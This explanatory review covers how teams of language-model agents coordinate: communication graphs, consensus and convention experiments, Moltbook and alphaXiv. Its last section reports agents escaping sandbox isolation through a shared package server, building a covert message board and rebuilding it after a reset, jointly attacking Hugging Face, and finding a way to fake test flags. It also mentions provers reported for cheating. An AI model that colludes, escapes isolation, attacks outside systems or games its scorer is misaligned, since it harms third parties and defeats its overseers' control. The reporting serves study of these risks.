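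| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

No channel was best for every model, and the model and the type of task each affected success more than the channel did. DeepSeek's success rate was 62 percent on combining tasks, 35 percent on neighbour tasks and 12 percent on mixing tasks. It did best with direct messages on neighbour tasks and with broadcasts on the other two types, which fits the example above. But each combination of settings was run only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

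To measure what coordination cost, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. The share of its performance that a team of k agents lost is

1 − (success rate of k agents) / (success rate of one agent)

For GPT-OSS-120B, the losses were:

| Agents | Combining tasks | Neighbour tasks | Mixing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
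| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

These percentages can make the losses in large teams look worse than they were. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's task became harder too. Its success rate on mixing tasks was 80 percent with two shares of data and 10 percent with a hundred. The "100 percent" loss for a team of a hundred is therefore a fall from 10 percent to zero.

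Most of the data would also have fit into one agent's context. An average share was 312 tokens, so a hundred shares came to about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of what these models can hold. The experiment is good evidence against dividing a small task among many agents, but weaker evidence about tasks too large for one agent.

The agents often chose a sensible communication graph. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find a maximum, they sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, forming a star. Nobody had appointed agent 0, but the instructions for some tasks suggested considering a coordinator, and the agents' numbering started at 0, which made it an obvious choice. DeepSeek's success rate on this task was 100 percent with direct messages or broadcasts and 80 percent with shared files.

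On mixing tasks, the success rate was zero in runs where a leader emerged and 33 percent in runs without one. Liu and colleagues think the leader had too much data to process. The sorting example makes this plausible, but the agents may also have turned to a leader more often on the hardest tasks, which would produce the same difference.

Teams with a good communication graph could still answer badly. In one team of a hundred, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In another, 86 agents agreed on one answer while the remaining 14 submitted eleven different ones. The agents were better at sharing information than at judging when they had enough of it and calculating the result.

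### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent structures that people had fixed in advance: unlinked agents, a star, a fully connected team and a hybrid. Each had the same tools and a similar token budget.

On financial analysis, the star scored 80.9 percent higher than the single agent. This work divides into separate parts. One agent can study a company's revenue while others study its costs and competitors, and the central agent needs only their conclusions. On web research, the star scored 0.2 percent higher than the single agent, and the fully connected team scored 9.2 percent higher. Direct contact between agents is probably more useful for web research because a page that one agent finds can change what the others should look for next.

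In a planning task about crafting objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. Each action changes which materials are available for the next, so an agent has to know everything that happened before. Passing this history between agents adds to a team's coordination overhead, and the team can do little work in parallel to make up for it.

Links also affected how mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues found that errors were amplified 17.2-fold among unlinked agents and 4.4-fold in the star, probably because the central agent could catch some of them. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the best structure from measurable properties of the task and the agents. It was correct for 87 percent of the configurations they had set aside for testing, which suggests that an operator doesn't have to try every structure. But the formula is based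 on small teams of 2025 models, and stronger models may lose less when they hand over work.

### Reaching agreement

Some tasks require agents to settle something among themselves, such as a common value or a division of roles, and have no final answer that a central agent could compute. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested five such tasks from AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark in which agents can message only their neighbours in a graph. The researchers kept the model and instructions the same and varied the graph, using 4 to 100 agents.

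The researchers tested chains, hierarchies, fully connected graphs and three kinds of graph from network science. A small-world graph has mostly local links and a few long ones. A scale-free graph has a few hubs with many links, and a Delaunay graph links points that lie close together on a map.

Sparse graphs were good enough when agents only had to avoid conflicts with their neighbours. In the colouring task, for example, each agent must choose a different colour from the agents it is linked to. With 100 agents, the success rate was 98 percent in the small-world graph, 97 percent in the scale-free graph and 81 percent in the Delaunay graph.

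For consensus, where all the agents must choose the same value, only full connection succeeded consistently. It also used fewer tokens. A hundred fully connected agents used about 2.6 million, while agents on the three sparse graphs used between 5.7 and 18.3 million and failed. Full connection needs more messages per round, but the agents stopped after three rounds instead of 11 to 19.

That saving comes partly from the design of the test. Orogat and colleagues allowed 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. When every agent is connected to every other, D is 1, so the limit is three rounds whatever the size of the team. The three rounds therefore do not show how quickly the agents would have agreed without that limit.

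The same rule makes the failures in sparse graphs more surprising, because news had enough time to cross the graph twice. Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to clusters of agents that could not merge. Yet agents in any connected graph could have agreed by following a simple procedure. Each agent proposes a number, then adopts and passes on the largest one it hears, as in the search for a maximum. After D rounds, they all hold the same number. Agreement was therefore possible in the sparse graphs, but the agents had to find such a procedure and follow it. Fully connected agents didn't need one, because each could see every proposal.

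Leader election, in which exactly one agent must take the role, is a partial exception. Full connection succeeded only in very small groups. The small-world and scale-free graphs failed at every size, while Delaunay graphs succeeded in some larger groups at a high cost. An agent can see all the others and still not know which of many similar agents should lead. Orogat and colleagues recommend full or nearly full connection for leader election, although their results hardly support this.

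Their comparison has two other weaknesses. They ran each configuration once, and in tasks such as colouring, the graph that carries the messages also determines which agents count as neighbours. A denser graph gives agents more information but also makes the puzzle harder, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Comparing commercial or open-source systems is an even less reliable test of structure. Orogat and colleagues asked several systems "What is 2+2?". Concordia, which routes all interaction through a central simulated environment, took about 30 seconds, while the researchers' own minimal program with the same basic structure took half a second. Nearly all of the delay came from how Concordia was implemented, but someone comparing it with a different kind of system could easily have blamed the central hub.

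### Choosing the graph automatically

If the best graph depends on the task, engineers would like software to find it. The software can't test every graph, because even 20 agents have 380 possible one-way links, each present or absent, which makes 2^380, or about 10^114, possible graphs.

GPTSwarm, an early system from 2024, learned which links between agents to keep. It gave each possible link a probability, drew trial graphs from those probabilities, ran a team with each graph and scored the results. It then raised the probabilities of links that tended to appear in successful teams. For example, if teams with a link from a planner to a tester average 70 points and teams without it average 50, the link becomes more likely in the next round. After many rounds, the useful links have high probabilities and the others have mostly disappeared. The search takes a lot of compute because every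 trial graph requires running a whole team.

AgentPrune, from later in 2024, started with a dense graph and removed links that contributed little. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes the method's purpose as reducing token costs. AgentPrune's developers reported savings of 28 to 73 percent with comparable results. Removing a link saves tokens because one agent no longer writes the message and another no longer reads it.

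Both methods settle on a graph before the agents start work. Researchers then trained programs, such as the graph neural network in G-Designer, to draw a different graph for each task. Such a program might produce a chain for a short coding job and a denser graph for a difficult question, without a new search each time. Li and colleagues object that these graphs still don't change during a run, even if the messages show that another agent should take part. Other recent systems have a powerful model direct messages as the work proceeds, which solves this problem but creates the same weak point as a star.

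Li and colleagues aim to avoid both problems by matching each message to the agents' declared skills. For a request to repair a program, their system, RAPS, could work like this:

1. Each agent declares what it can do. One declares that it analyses problems, another that it writes Python, and a third that it tests code.
2. The request goes to a default starting agent, here the analyst.
3. The analyst adds the request to its context and writes a message saying that a Python function handles dates incorrectly. It does not name a recipient.
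4. A matching program, called a broker, compares the message with the other agents' declarations. It can score how similar the texts are or ask a language model to choose.
5. The broker sends the message to the best match, the Python agent. If it always chooses one recipient, the graph becomes a chain, but it can also choose several.
6. The Python agent writes a correction, and the broker matches this new message in the same way, perhaps with the tester.
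7. The process stops when the active agents signal that they have finished or when they reach a step limit. One agent then writes the final answer from all the messages.

Agents can revise their declarations as the work changes. Each agent also keeps a running estimate of how reliable the others are, so it can ignore one that repeatedly sends bad information. Li and colleagues report better results than existing methods on five benchmarks.

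This approach avoids learning a separate probability for every link, which would be impractical for thousands of agents. But if 10,000 agents each write one message per step, matching every message against every other agent's declaration still takes almost 100 million comparisons per step. That might be feasible with a fast similarity score, especially with a good index, but using a language model for each comparison would not be practical.

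### Reviewers that see less

Extra information can make an agent perform worse, particularly when it is checking someone else's work. A reviewer who reads a flawed argument may follow it to the same wrong conclusion. Google's Teamwork, part of its Antigravity coding environment, withholds some information to avoid this.

Google (2026) reported results from Teamwork on 31 August and further results on 13 November in Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*. According to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, each agent receives only the files and tools it needs for its part of the task. Its result then goes to critics and independent auditors, who check the answer without relying on the agent's reasoning. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) adds that limiting the files is also supposed to keep agents from losing track of their task over several days.

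If three reviewers each miss a certain mistake 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers removes one cause of shared errors, but copies of one model may still miss the same mistakes.

Teamwork uses automatic checks, which Google calls "falsifiers". These include test suites, simulators, the proof checker Lean and measurements of a program's speed. When the agents translate a large program into another programming language, they can start on a module only once the modules it depends on compile. Teamwork checks the result against the original, unchanged tests to keep agents from leaving placeholders for missing parts or rewriting a test until their code passes.

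By Google's account, agents used Teamwork to replace the remaining C++ code in its Zircon operating-system kernel with 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The new version passed its tests and started on real hardware. Agents also translated a video decoder. At first they had only correctness tests, which did not show where the program spent its time, and their version was four times slower than the original. After they received tools for finding the slow parts, it became 20 to 30 percent faster than the original.

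An agent's instructions and the information it can see probably matter more than its job title. In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, Orogat and colleagues found that calling an agent a "data scientist" or an "engineer" made almost no difference to its work. Detailed instructions from experts helped a great deal on several tasks, with or without a title. This suggests that telling an agent it is an independent reviewer would achieve little if it could still read the author's argument.

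Teamwork's communication graph varies with the problem. Infobae's *Google Antigravity y Gemini 3.7 Flash resuelven problemas de ingeniería* (2026) explains that people write "patterns" that specify the agents' roles and the checks their work must pass, and the software decides during the run how many agents the problem needs. A pattern such as repeated criticism can be reused for mathematics, programming or engineering.

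The published results don't show how much the restricted review contributed. Google reports a score of 71 percent on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 proof tasks in theoretical computer science. Diario TI's *Google lanza Teamwork* points out that this figure comes from internal tests and that an earlier multi-agent system had scored 67.7 percent. The difference is about ten tasks, which a better model could explain. The automatic grader also makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders on just over 90 percent of a sample. A direct test would use the same model with two groups of reviewers, one that sees the author's reasoning and one that doesn't, and count how many planted errors each group finds.

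### From a hundred agents to a thousand

Controlled comparisons of communication structures mostly involve tens of agents, and the largest teams in Liu's and Orogat's experiments had 100. Designed systems are often about the same size. Google used 93 subagents, which made 15,314 model calls, to build a simple operating system that could run the video game Doom. OpenAI used more than 100 times as many agents on Navier–Stokes.

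In 2024, Qian and colleagues introduced MacNet in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They arranged agents in graphs without loops and ran networks of more than 1,000 agents. An agent at each point of the graph produced or improved a solution, while an agent on each link criticised it and gave instructions for the next version. Agents passed on only the latest solution, without the discussion behind it, so their contexts did not fill up.

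As the network grew, the results improved slowly at first, then faster, and finally levelled off. Irregular graphs did better than regular ones such as chains, trees and meshes, possibly because random links give some solutions a short path to distant agents without the overhead of connecting every pair.

MacNet's figure of 1,000 agents counts every link as an agent. If 45 points are all connected to each other, they have 990 links, which makes 1,035 agents: 45 that produce solutions and 990 critics. MacNet therefore shows that a large network can pass work along and refine it, but not that a thousand agents can divide up a long project and keep track of one another's progress. It also used models that are now far out of date.

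Full connection was the only structure that reliably produced consensus in the smaller experiments, but it is impractical with 10,000 agents, and none of those experiments tested consensus at that size. A very large population would probably have to reach agreement in small groups and then among representatives of those groups. Whether agents can do this reliably is uncertain, because Orogat and colleagues' hierarchies did not consistently reach consensus even with 100 agents or fewer.

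## Coordination that no one designed, in experiments and on open platforms

The agents in Orogat and colleagues' consensus tests were told to agree, but agents can also settle on a common choice, specialise or adopt rules without being asked. The clearest evidence comes from simple games in which an agent does little more than pick a letter. On open platforms, agents do something closer to real work, but it is harder to tell what they developed themselves from what their owners gave them.

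### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether agents would agree on a question that has no right answer. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

The agents start evenly split between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z". At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it the current opinion of every other agent, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and its prompt does not mention agreement or offer any reward for it. The program also keeps swapping the names of the two opinions, because models tend to prefer one name to the other. When the names were "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to correct.

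Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, with about ten turns per agent, agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo under the same conditions never did.

One formula describes nearly all the models. If N₊ agents support the first opinion and N₋ support the second, the first opinion's lead is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

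P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 percent of the group holds an opinion, m = 0.2.

| Majority force β | Chance that an agent chooses the 60 percent opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 83% |

When β = 1, agents reproduce the existing split. When β is above 1, they exaggerate it, so a small accidental lead tends to grow. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, which line up with the majority when the temperature is low enough. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against small majorities.

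Complete agreement requires a stronger force, because a single dissenter breaks it. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). For β = 2, that is 1.8 percent, or about one dissenter among 50 agents and 18 among 1,000. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β must exceed ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues also derive. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 10,000.

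As the group grows, the threshold rises slowly, but for most models the majority force falls. The size at which the two meet is the largest group that can be expected to agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The newest of these models dates from June 2024, so the limits are weak evidence about current models.

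The cause of the limit is also uncertain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that it comes from how models read long lists, since an agent has to judge from hundreds of separate entries which side is ahead. De Marzo and colleagues had checked for this and found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. One could test the two explanations by giving the agents the totals instead of the list. If the limit then disappeared, an operator could avoid it with a line of code that computes the totals.

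AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares the limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. The comparison does not show that agents organise themselves better than people do, because no people played this game, and a person who could see a running tally could follow the majority in a group of any size.

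Agents can agree without cooperating. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. To do that, they would have to divide the work, keep track of what others know, and resist the majority when it is wrong.

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies by De Marzo's group that have not yet been peer-reviewed. In one, models compared the lengths of lines and made no mistakes when they worked alone. They began to give wrong answers when they were told in a prompt that a group of other participants had given wrong answers, especially if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids".

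The other study simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between positions on subjects such as environmental policy. Some groups settled for a long time on a position that their members would have rejected individually, because chance had given it an early majority. A few stubborn supporters of such a position could also win over the other agents, which kept to it after the stubborn ones had gone. This resembles Zollman's researchers abandoning the better treatment, except that they were responding to misleading evidence, while these agents had no evidence except each other's opinions.

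### How conventions form

De Marzo's agents could see the whole group, but those in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) met only in pairs and did not know that they belonged to a population. At each meeting, both agents picked a letter from a list of ten, and they gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. No reward depended on the whole population agreeing.

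Populations of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so by round 15. Populations of 200 also settled on one. A letter that succeeds in a few early meetings enters more agents' memories, which makes it more likely to succeed in later ones.

Some of this agreement came from preferences the agents already had. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, they always settled on A, because nearly every agent picked it first. But populations also favoured certain letters even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with Q or M, but after a failed match switch from M to Q more readily than from Q to M. The population will then drift towards Q. Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority could replace an established convention with its own. In similar experiments with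 people, a minority of about 25 percent was enough.

The size of a population can change which convention it adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used pairs of words instead of letters. To simulate very large populations with less computation, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each word given each possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", populations settled on "her" for two models and "his" for two others, although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

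Chance mattered less in larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with 24 agents may therefore not predict what several thousand will do, even in a game this simple.

In both experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) let each agent meet only its three neighbours in a network. They placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash in each of the eight networks that Mason and Watts had used for their oil-search game. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten encounters, depending on the run. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs, for a total of 432.

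In four of the networks, short paths connect all the members, and longer memory made the agents settle more slowly. In the other four, which have tight clusters or a more central structure, longer memory made the agents settle sooner, but into several competing conventions.

The way agents chose their letters suggests why. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the choices closely matched a rule called fictitious play, in which an agent picks the letter with the highest expected score:

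100b − 50(1 − b)

Here b is the share of remembered partners that chose the letter, 100 is the reward for a match and 50 is the penalty for a mismatch. If eight of the last ten partners chose Q, the expected score for Q is 100 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = 70. An agent in a tight cluster meets the same few neighbours repeatedly, so a longer memory probably strengthens its commitment to the local letter. An agent that links two clusters meets partners that use different letters, so it often fails to match. These linking agents were indeed less successful than agents in tight clusters.

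An operator who wants agreement should therefore avoid tight clusters, though they may be useful for keeping several groups on different approaches. But choosing a line of research is much harder than choosing a letter, and a group that finds a proof has a reason to change its approach that agents in this game never have.

### Coordination through objects

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages or seeing each other's opinions. Ants, for example, leave chemical trails that other ants follow. Harvard's engineering school describes this as stigmergy, in which individuals change their environment and respond to the changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as equivalents for language-model agents. Anthropic's thousand-agent Fermat team coordinated partly this way.

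A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how far agents can get with such traces. Envisioning's encyclopedia entry *SwarmWorld* (2026) identifies it as a paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler from August 2026. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the researchers put 200 identical agents with no assigned roles into a simulated world of 72 by 54 squares. The world had materials such as chitin, minerals and seaweed, and recurring droughts, storms and pollution. The agents had to gather materials, build devices and write programs to control them, so that the world could better withstand these disasters.

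The study compared four conditions:

| Condition | World | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | What agents could take from others' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Shared | Allowed | Could copy and edit programs |
| No communication | Shared | Blocked | Could observe devices and copy programs |
| No explicit culture | Shared | Blocked | Saw only physical changes, with no program copying, authors or versions |
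| Independent search | 100 agents in 100 separate worlds | Blocked | Nothing |

When copying was possible, agents could develop a design without discussing it. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it on its own device to compare the two. Envisioning reports that agents more often started reusing a technology after observing it than after hearing about it.

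The agents also divided up the work. Some travelled widely to explore and experiment, while others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them. Individual agents switched roles as needs changed. The devices probably encouraged this division, since a machine that needs maintenance gives a nearby agent a reason to stay.

The researchers then removed all the agents and exposed the devices they had built to a series of disasters, scoring how much service the devices as a whole kept providing. Worlds with no explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25 percent more than the 0.0356 for independent search, even though the independent search figure used the best of the 100 separate worlds. Envisioning reports that independent search remained competitive for the single best device.

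Messages and copied programs cannot explain the 25 percent advantage, because agents in the third condition had neither. The agents may have coordinated through physical traces. The shared world may also have had more devices, because many agents worked on it and only one worked on each of the separate worlds. A better comparison would put the same number of agents into one world but hide each agent's devices from the others.

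The benefits of talking were less clear. Envisioning reports that explicit culture increased collaboration, but that how useful it was in practice depended on which outcome the researchers measured and over what period.

*TerraLingua*, a simulation in which agents have limited lifespans but the objects they make remain after they die, gives similar results. Norms, a division of labour and attempts at government appeared among the agents, and later agents built on these objects in several different ways. However, the study relied on an "AI Anthropologist" to analyse this behaviour, which may describe a coincidence as a norm.

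### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social platform, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its agents run on their owners' hardware through OpenClaw, a program that lets language models operate other software. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses an archive of 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from 28 January to 20 February 2026.

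Most of these agents hardly took part. When Yee and Koh grouped them by their position in the network of replies and mentions, 93.5 percent fell into a low-activity group, 4.9 percent were active contributors, 1.5 percent connected different communities, and fewer than a hundred agents were major hubs. Yee and Koh interpret this as role specialisation. But a frequent poster does not necessarily have a role that others rely on, and many websites used by people also have a small active core. The SwarmWorld agents that maintained devices while others explored are better evidence of a division of labour.

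Yee and Koh also studied how phrases spread. They defined a cascade as a set of posts by at least two agents that share a sequence of two to five words, and found 10,323. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so the number of cascades of size s is proportional to s^(−2.57). Cascades above a given size are therefore about 37 times as common as cascades above ten times that size (10^1.57 ≈ 37). Most phrases hardly spread, but a few reach a large part of the platform. Yee and Koh warn that harmful content could spread as widely before anyone notices.

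This definition of a cascade is very broad, though. Two agents that both write "language model" would form a cascade, even if neither had read the other's post. Agents that run the same model or use the same default instructions will often choose the same words, so some of these cascades may reflect what the agents had in common from the start rather than any influence between them.

The same problem affects the finding that contagion was "saturating", meaning that each further exposure to a phrase added less to the chance of adopting it. Yee and Koh fitted this formula, where p is the probability of adoption and x is the number of exposures:

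ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²

If x is a simple count of exposures, p is 0.8 percent with no exposures, 9 percent after 10, and 22 percent after 20. The second ten exposures add more than the first ten. The curve flattens only after that and peaks at about 22 exposures.

A second analysis found that each additional exposure was associated with a 47 percent *lower* rate of adoption at any given moment. Repetition may not be the cause, because agents that readily adopt a phrase do so early, and those that have seen it many times without using it are mostly agents that were unlikely to use it anyway.

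Collaboration was rare and apparently unsuccessful. Of 60,045 technical discussions, only 164 met Yee and Koh's criteria for collaboration, which included having at least three agents and five comments and lasting at least 30 minutes. They scored each discussion from 0 to 1 and compared it with single-agent threads of similar length in the same community. The collaborative discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, and only 11 of them (6.7 percent) reached 0.5, the threshold for success.

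Yee and Koh acknowledge that several agents may have gathered around the harder problems. The scoring is a bigger weakness, because it gave up to 0.3 points for the quality of the comments and the other 0.7 for including code and tests and writing valid syntax. Useless code with a useless test could therefore count as a success, even though a discussion that solved the problem in plain words could not. The result does not show that collaboration made the agents' answers worse.

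Human involvement makes all these findings harder to interpret. Yee and Koh treat Moltbook as a place where only agents can post, but each agent has an owner, who can tell it what to write. The archive records neither those instructions nor which model an agent runs. If a hundred owners ask their agents to promote the same joke, the data will show a cascade among agents. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the archive alone how much of the activity was emergent. They would need the agents' prompts and transcripts, or a similar platform on which they control both.

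### A research community on alphaXiv

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories did research on alphaXiv, a platform for publishing and discussing preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The laboratories had links to Stanford, MIT, ETH Zurich and other institutions. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* that the agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged nearly 9,500 messages in 229 chats they had created.

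Each community on alphaXiv developed its own norms. Agents could publicly withdraw a mistaken claim before the paper came out, and failed experiments counted as much as successful ones. These practices are familiar from human science, so the agents did not have to invent them. Norms also developed on the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents built in July, and some of Google DeepMind's provers reported others for cheating.

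As the number of studies grew, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers examined the code, reran experiments on the original data, and found mistakes that a reader of the text would have missed. This is a stronger check than the one in De Marzo's follow-up study, where agents could rely only on other participants' answers. It is not clear how much the journal was the agents' own idea, since people ran the laboratories.

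The agents on alphaXiv sent fewer than ten messages each, or less than one a week, while the agents working on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes problem sent about 270 each in less than four days. If the alphaXiv agents influenced each other much at all, most of that influence must therefore have come through published papers, code and reviews. Almost 1,000 agents produced 936 studies, so many agents may have worked mostly alone.

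Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which:

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write, so the agents' lead in rigour needs confirmation from human experts. Such a preference would make the small human lead in novelty more convincing. The scores also do not show whether the norms or the journal improved the research. To measure that, the organisers could have given only half of the laboratories access to reviews and compared the two groups' papers.

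People chose the general directions of research and set the budgets. Within those limits, the agents often picked familiar topics or slight variations on existing tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, cites work with older models in which research agents also explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Conformity between agents could cause this, but so could the models' similar training. People also had to decide afterwards which of the papers' results deserved attention.

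## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together

The agents on Moltbook and alphaXiv met on platforms that people had set up for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone turned a package server into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. They examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26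 June to 13 July and could remove confidential details from their report. It did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

### How a package server became a channel

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In most training and testing, it gave the agents no way to contact each other. Many of them could use Artifactory, an internal package server that let them install software without using the public internet. The intended communication graph therefore linked these agents to the same server but not to each other. Agents could write to the server as well as read from it, so it was also a shared store.

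OpenAI traces the first use of this channel to an accident. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to break into the server to reach them and failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent needed a file about proteins, which, according to SC Media (2026), OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and wrote a note on the server asking for it.

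Starting the next day, agents browsing the server found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. The agents helped each other even though they were running different models and working on different tasks.

By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. Agents had now used one server to cross two isolation boundaries, the one between agents and the one around the whole population. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

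On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the server with a fresh copy, which also erased the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders of its response did not yet understand how significant the board was, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now accepts that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

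The repair removed the old messages and closed known flaws, but many agents were still connected to one server where they could leave traces. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents recreated the board two days later by a completely different mechanism, putting their messages in folder names.

### Five days in July

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from Wijk and colleagues, who had to reconstruct many of them.

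| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents are communicating through the server again |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent stuck on an impossible task starts the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent with the same task takes over the first one's notes and begins to assign work |
| 10 July | An agent finds the credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online and posts them |
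| 11 July, early morning | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and another agent posts a confirmed method |
| 11 July, afternoon | Hundreds of agents are taking part, and one runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

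Nobody has explained publicly why so many agents stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended their runs. By then, agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. OpenAI counts 41 workers and says agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when an alert led the company to investigate. It connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day.

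OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of them. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for both models to measure their full ability.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. That is about 58 per agent, roughly a fifth as many as each agent sent on the Navier–Stokes problem. However, many of the board's members joined late, and a single post could reach everyone who looked at it. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages by their opening words. Of those they could sort, about half shared information or replied to someone, and more than a quarter asked for something. Only about one in twenty was explicitly about coordination, such as an assignment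 or a request to wait.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability does not lead to the flag.

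OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This difference fits the other evidence that agents with broken tasks drove the incident, although some difference would be expected anyway, because an agent that quickly solves its task has no reason to look for help.

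Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check transcripts to see how the flags were found. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would make this check.

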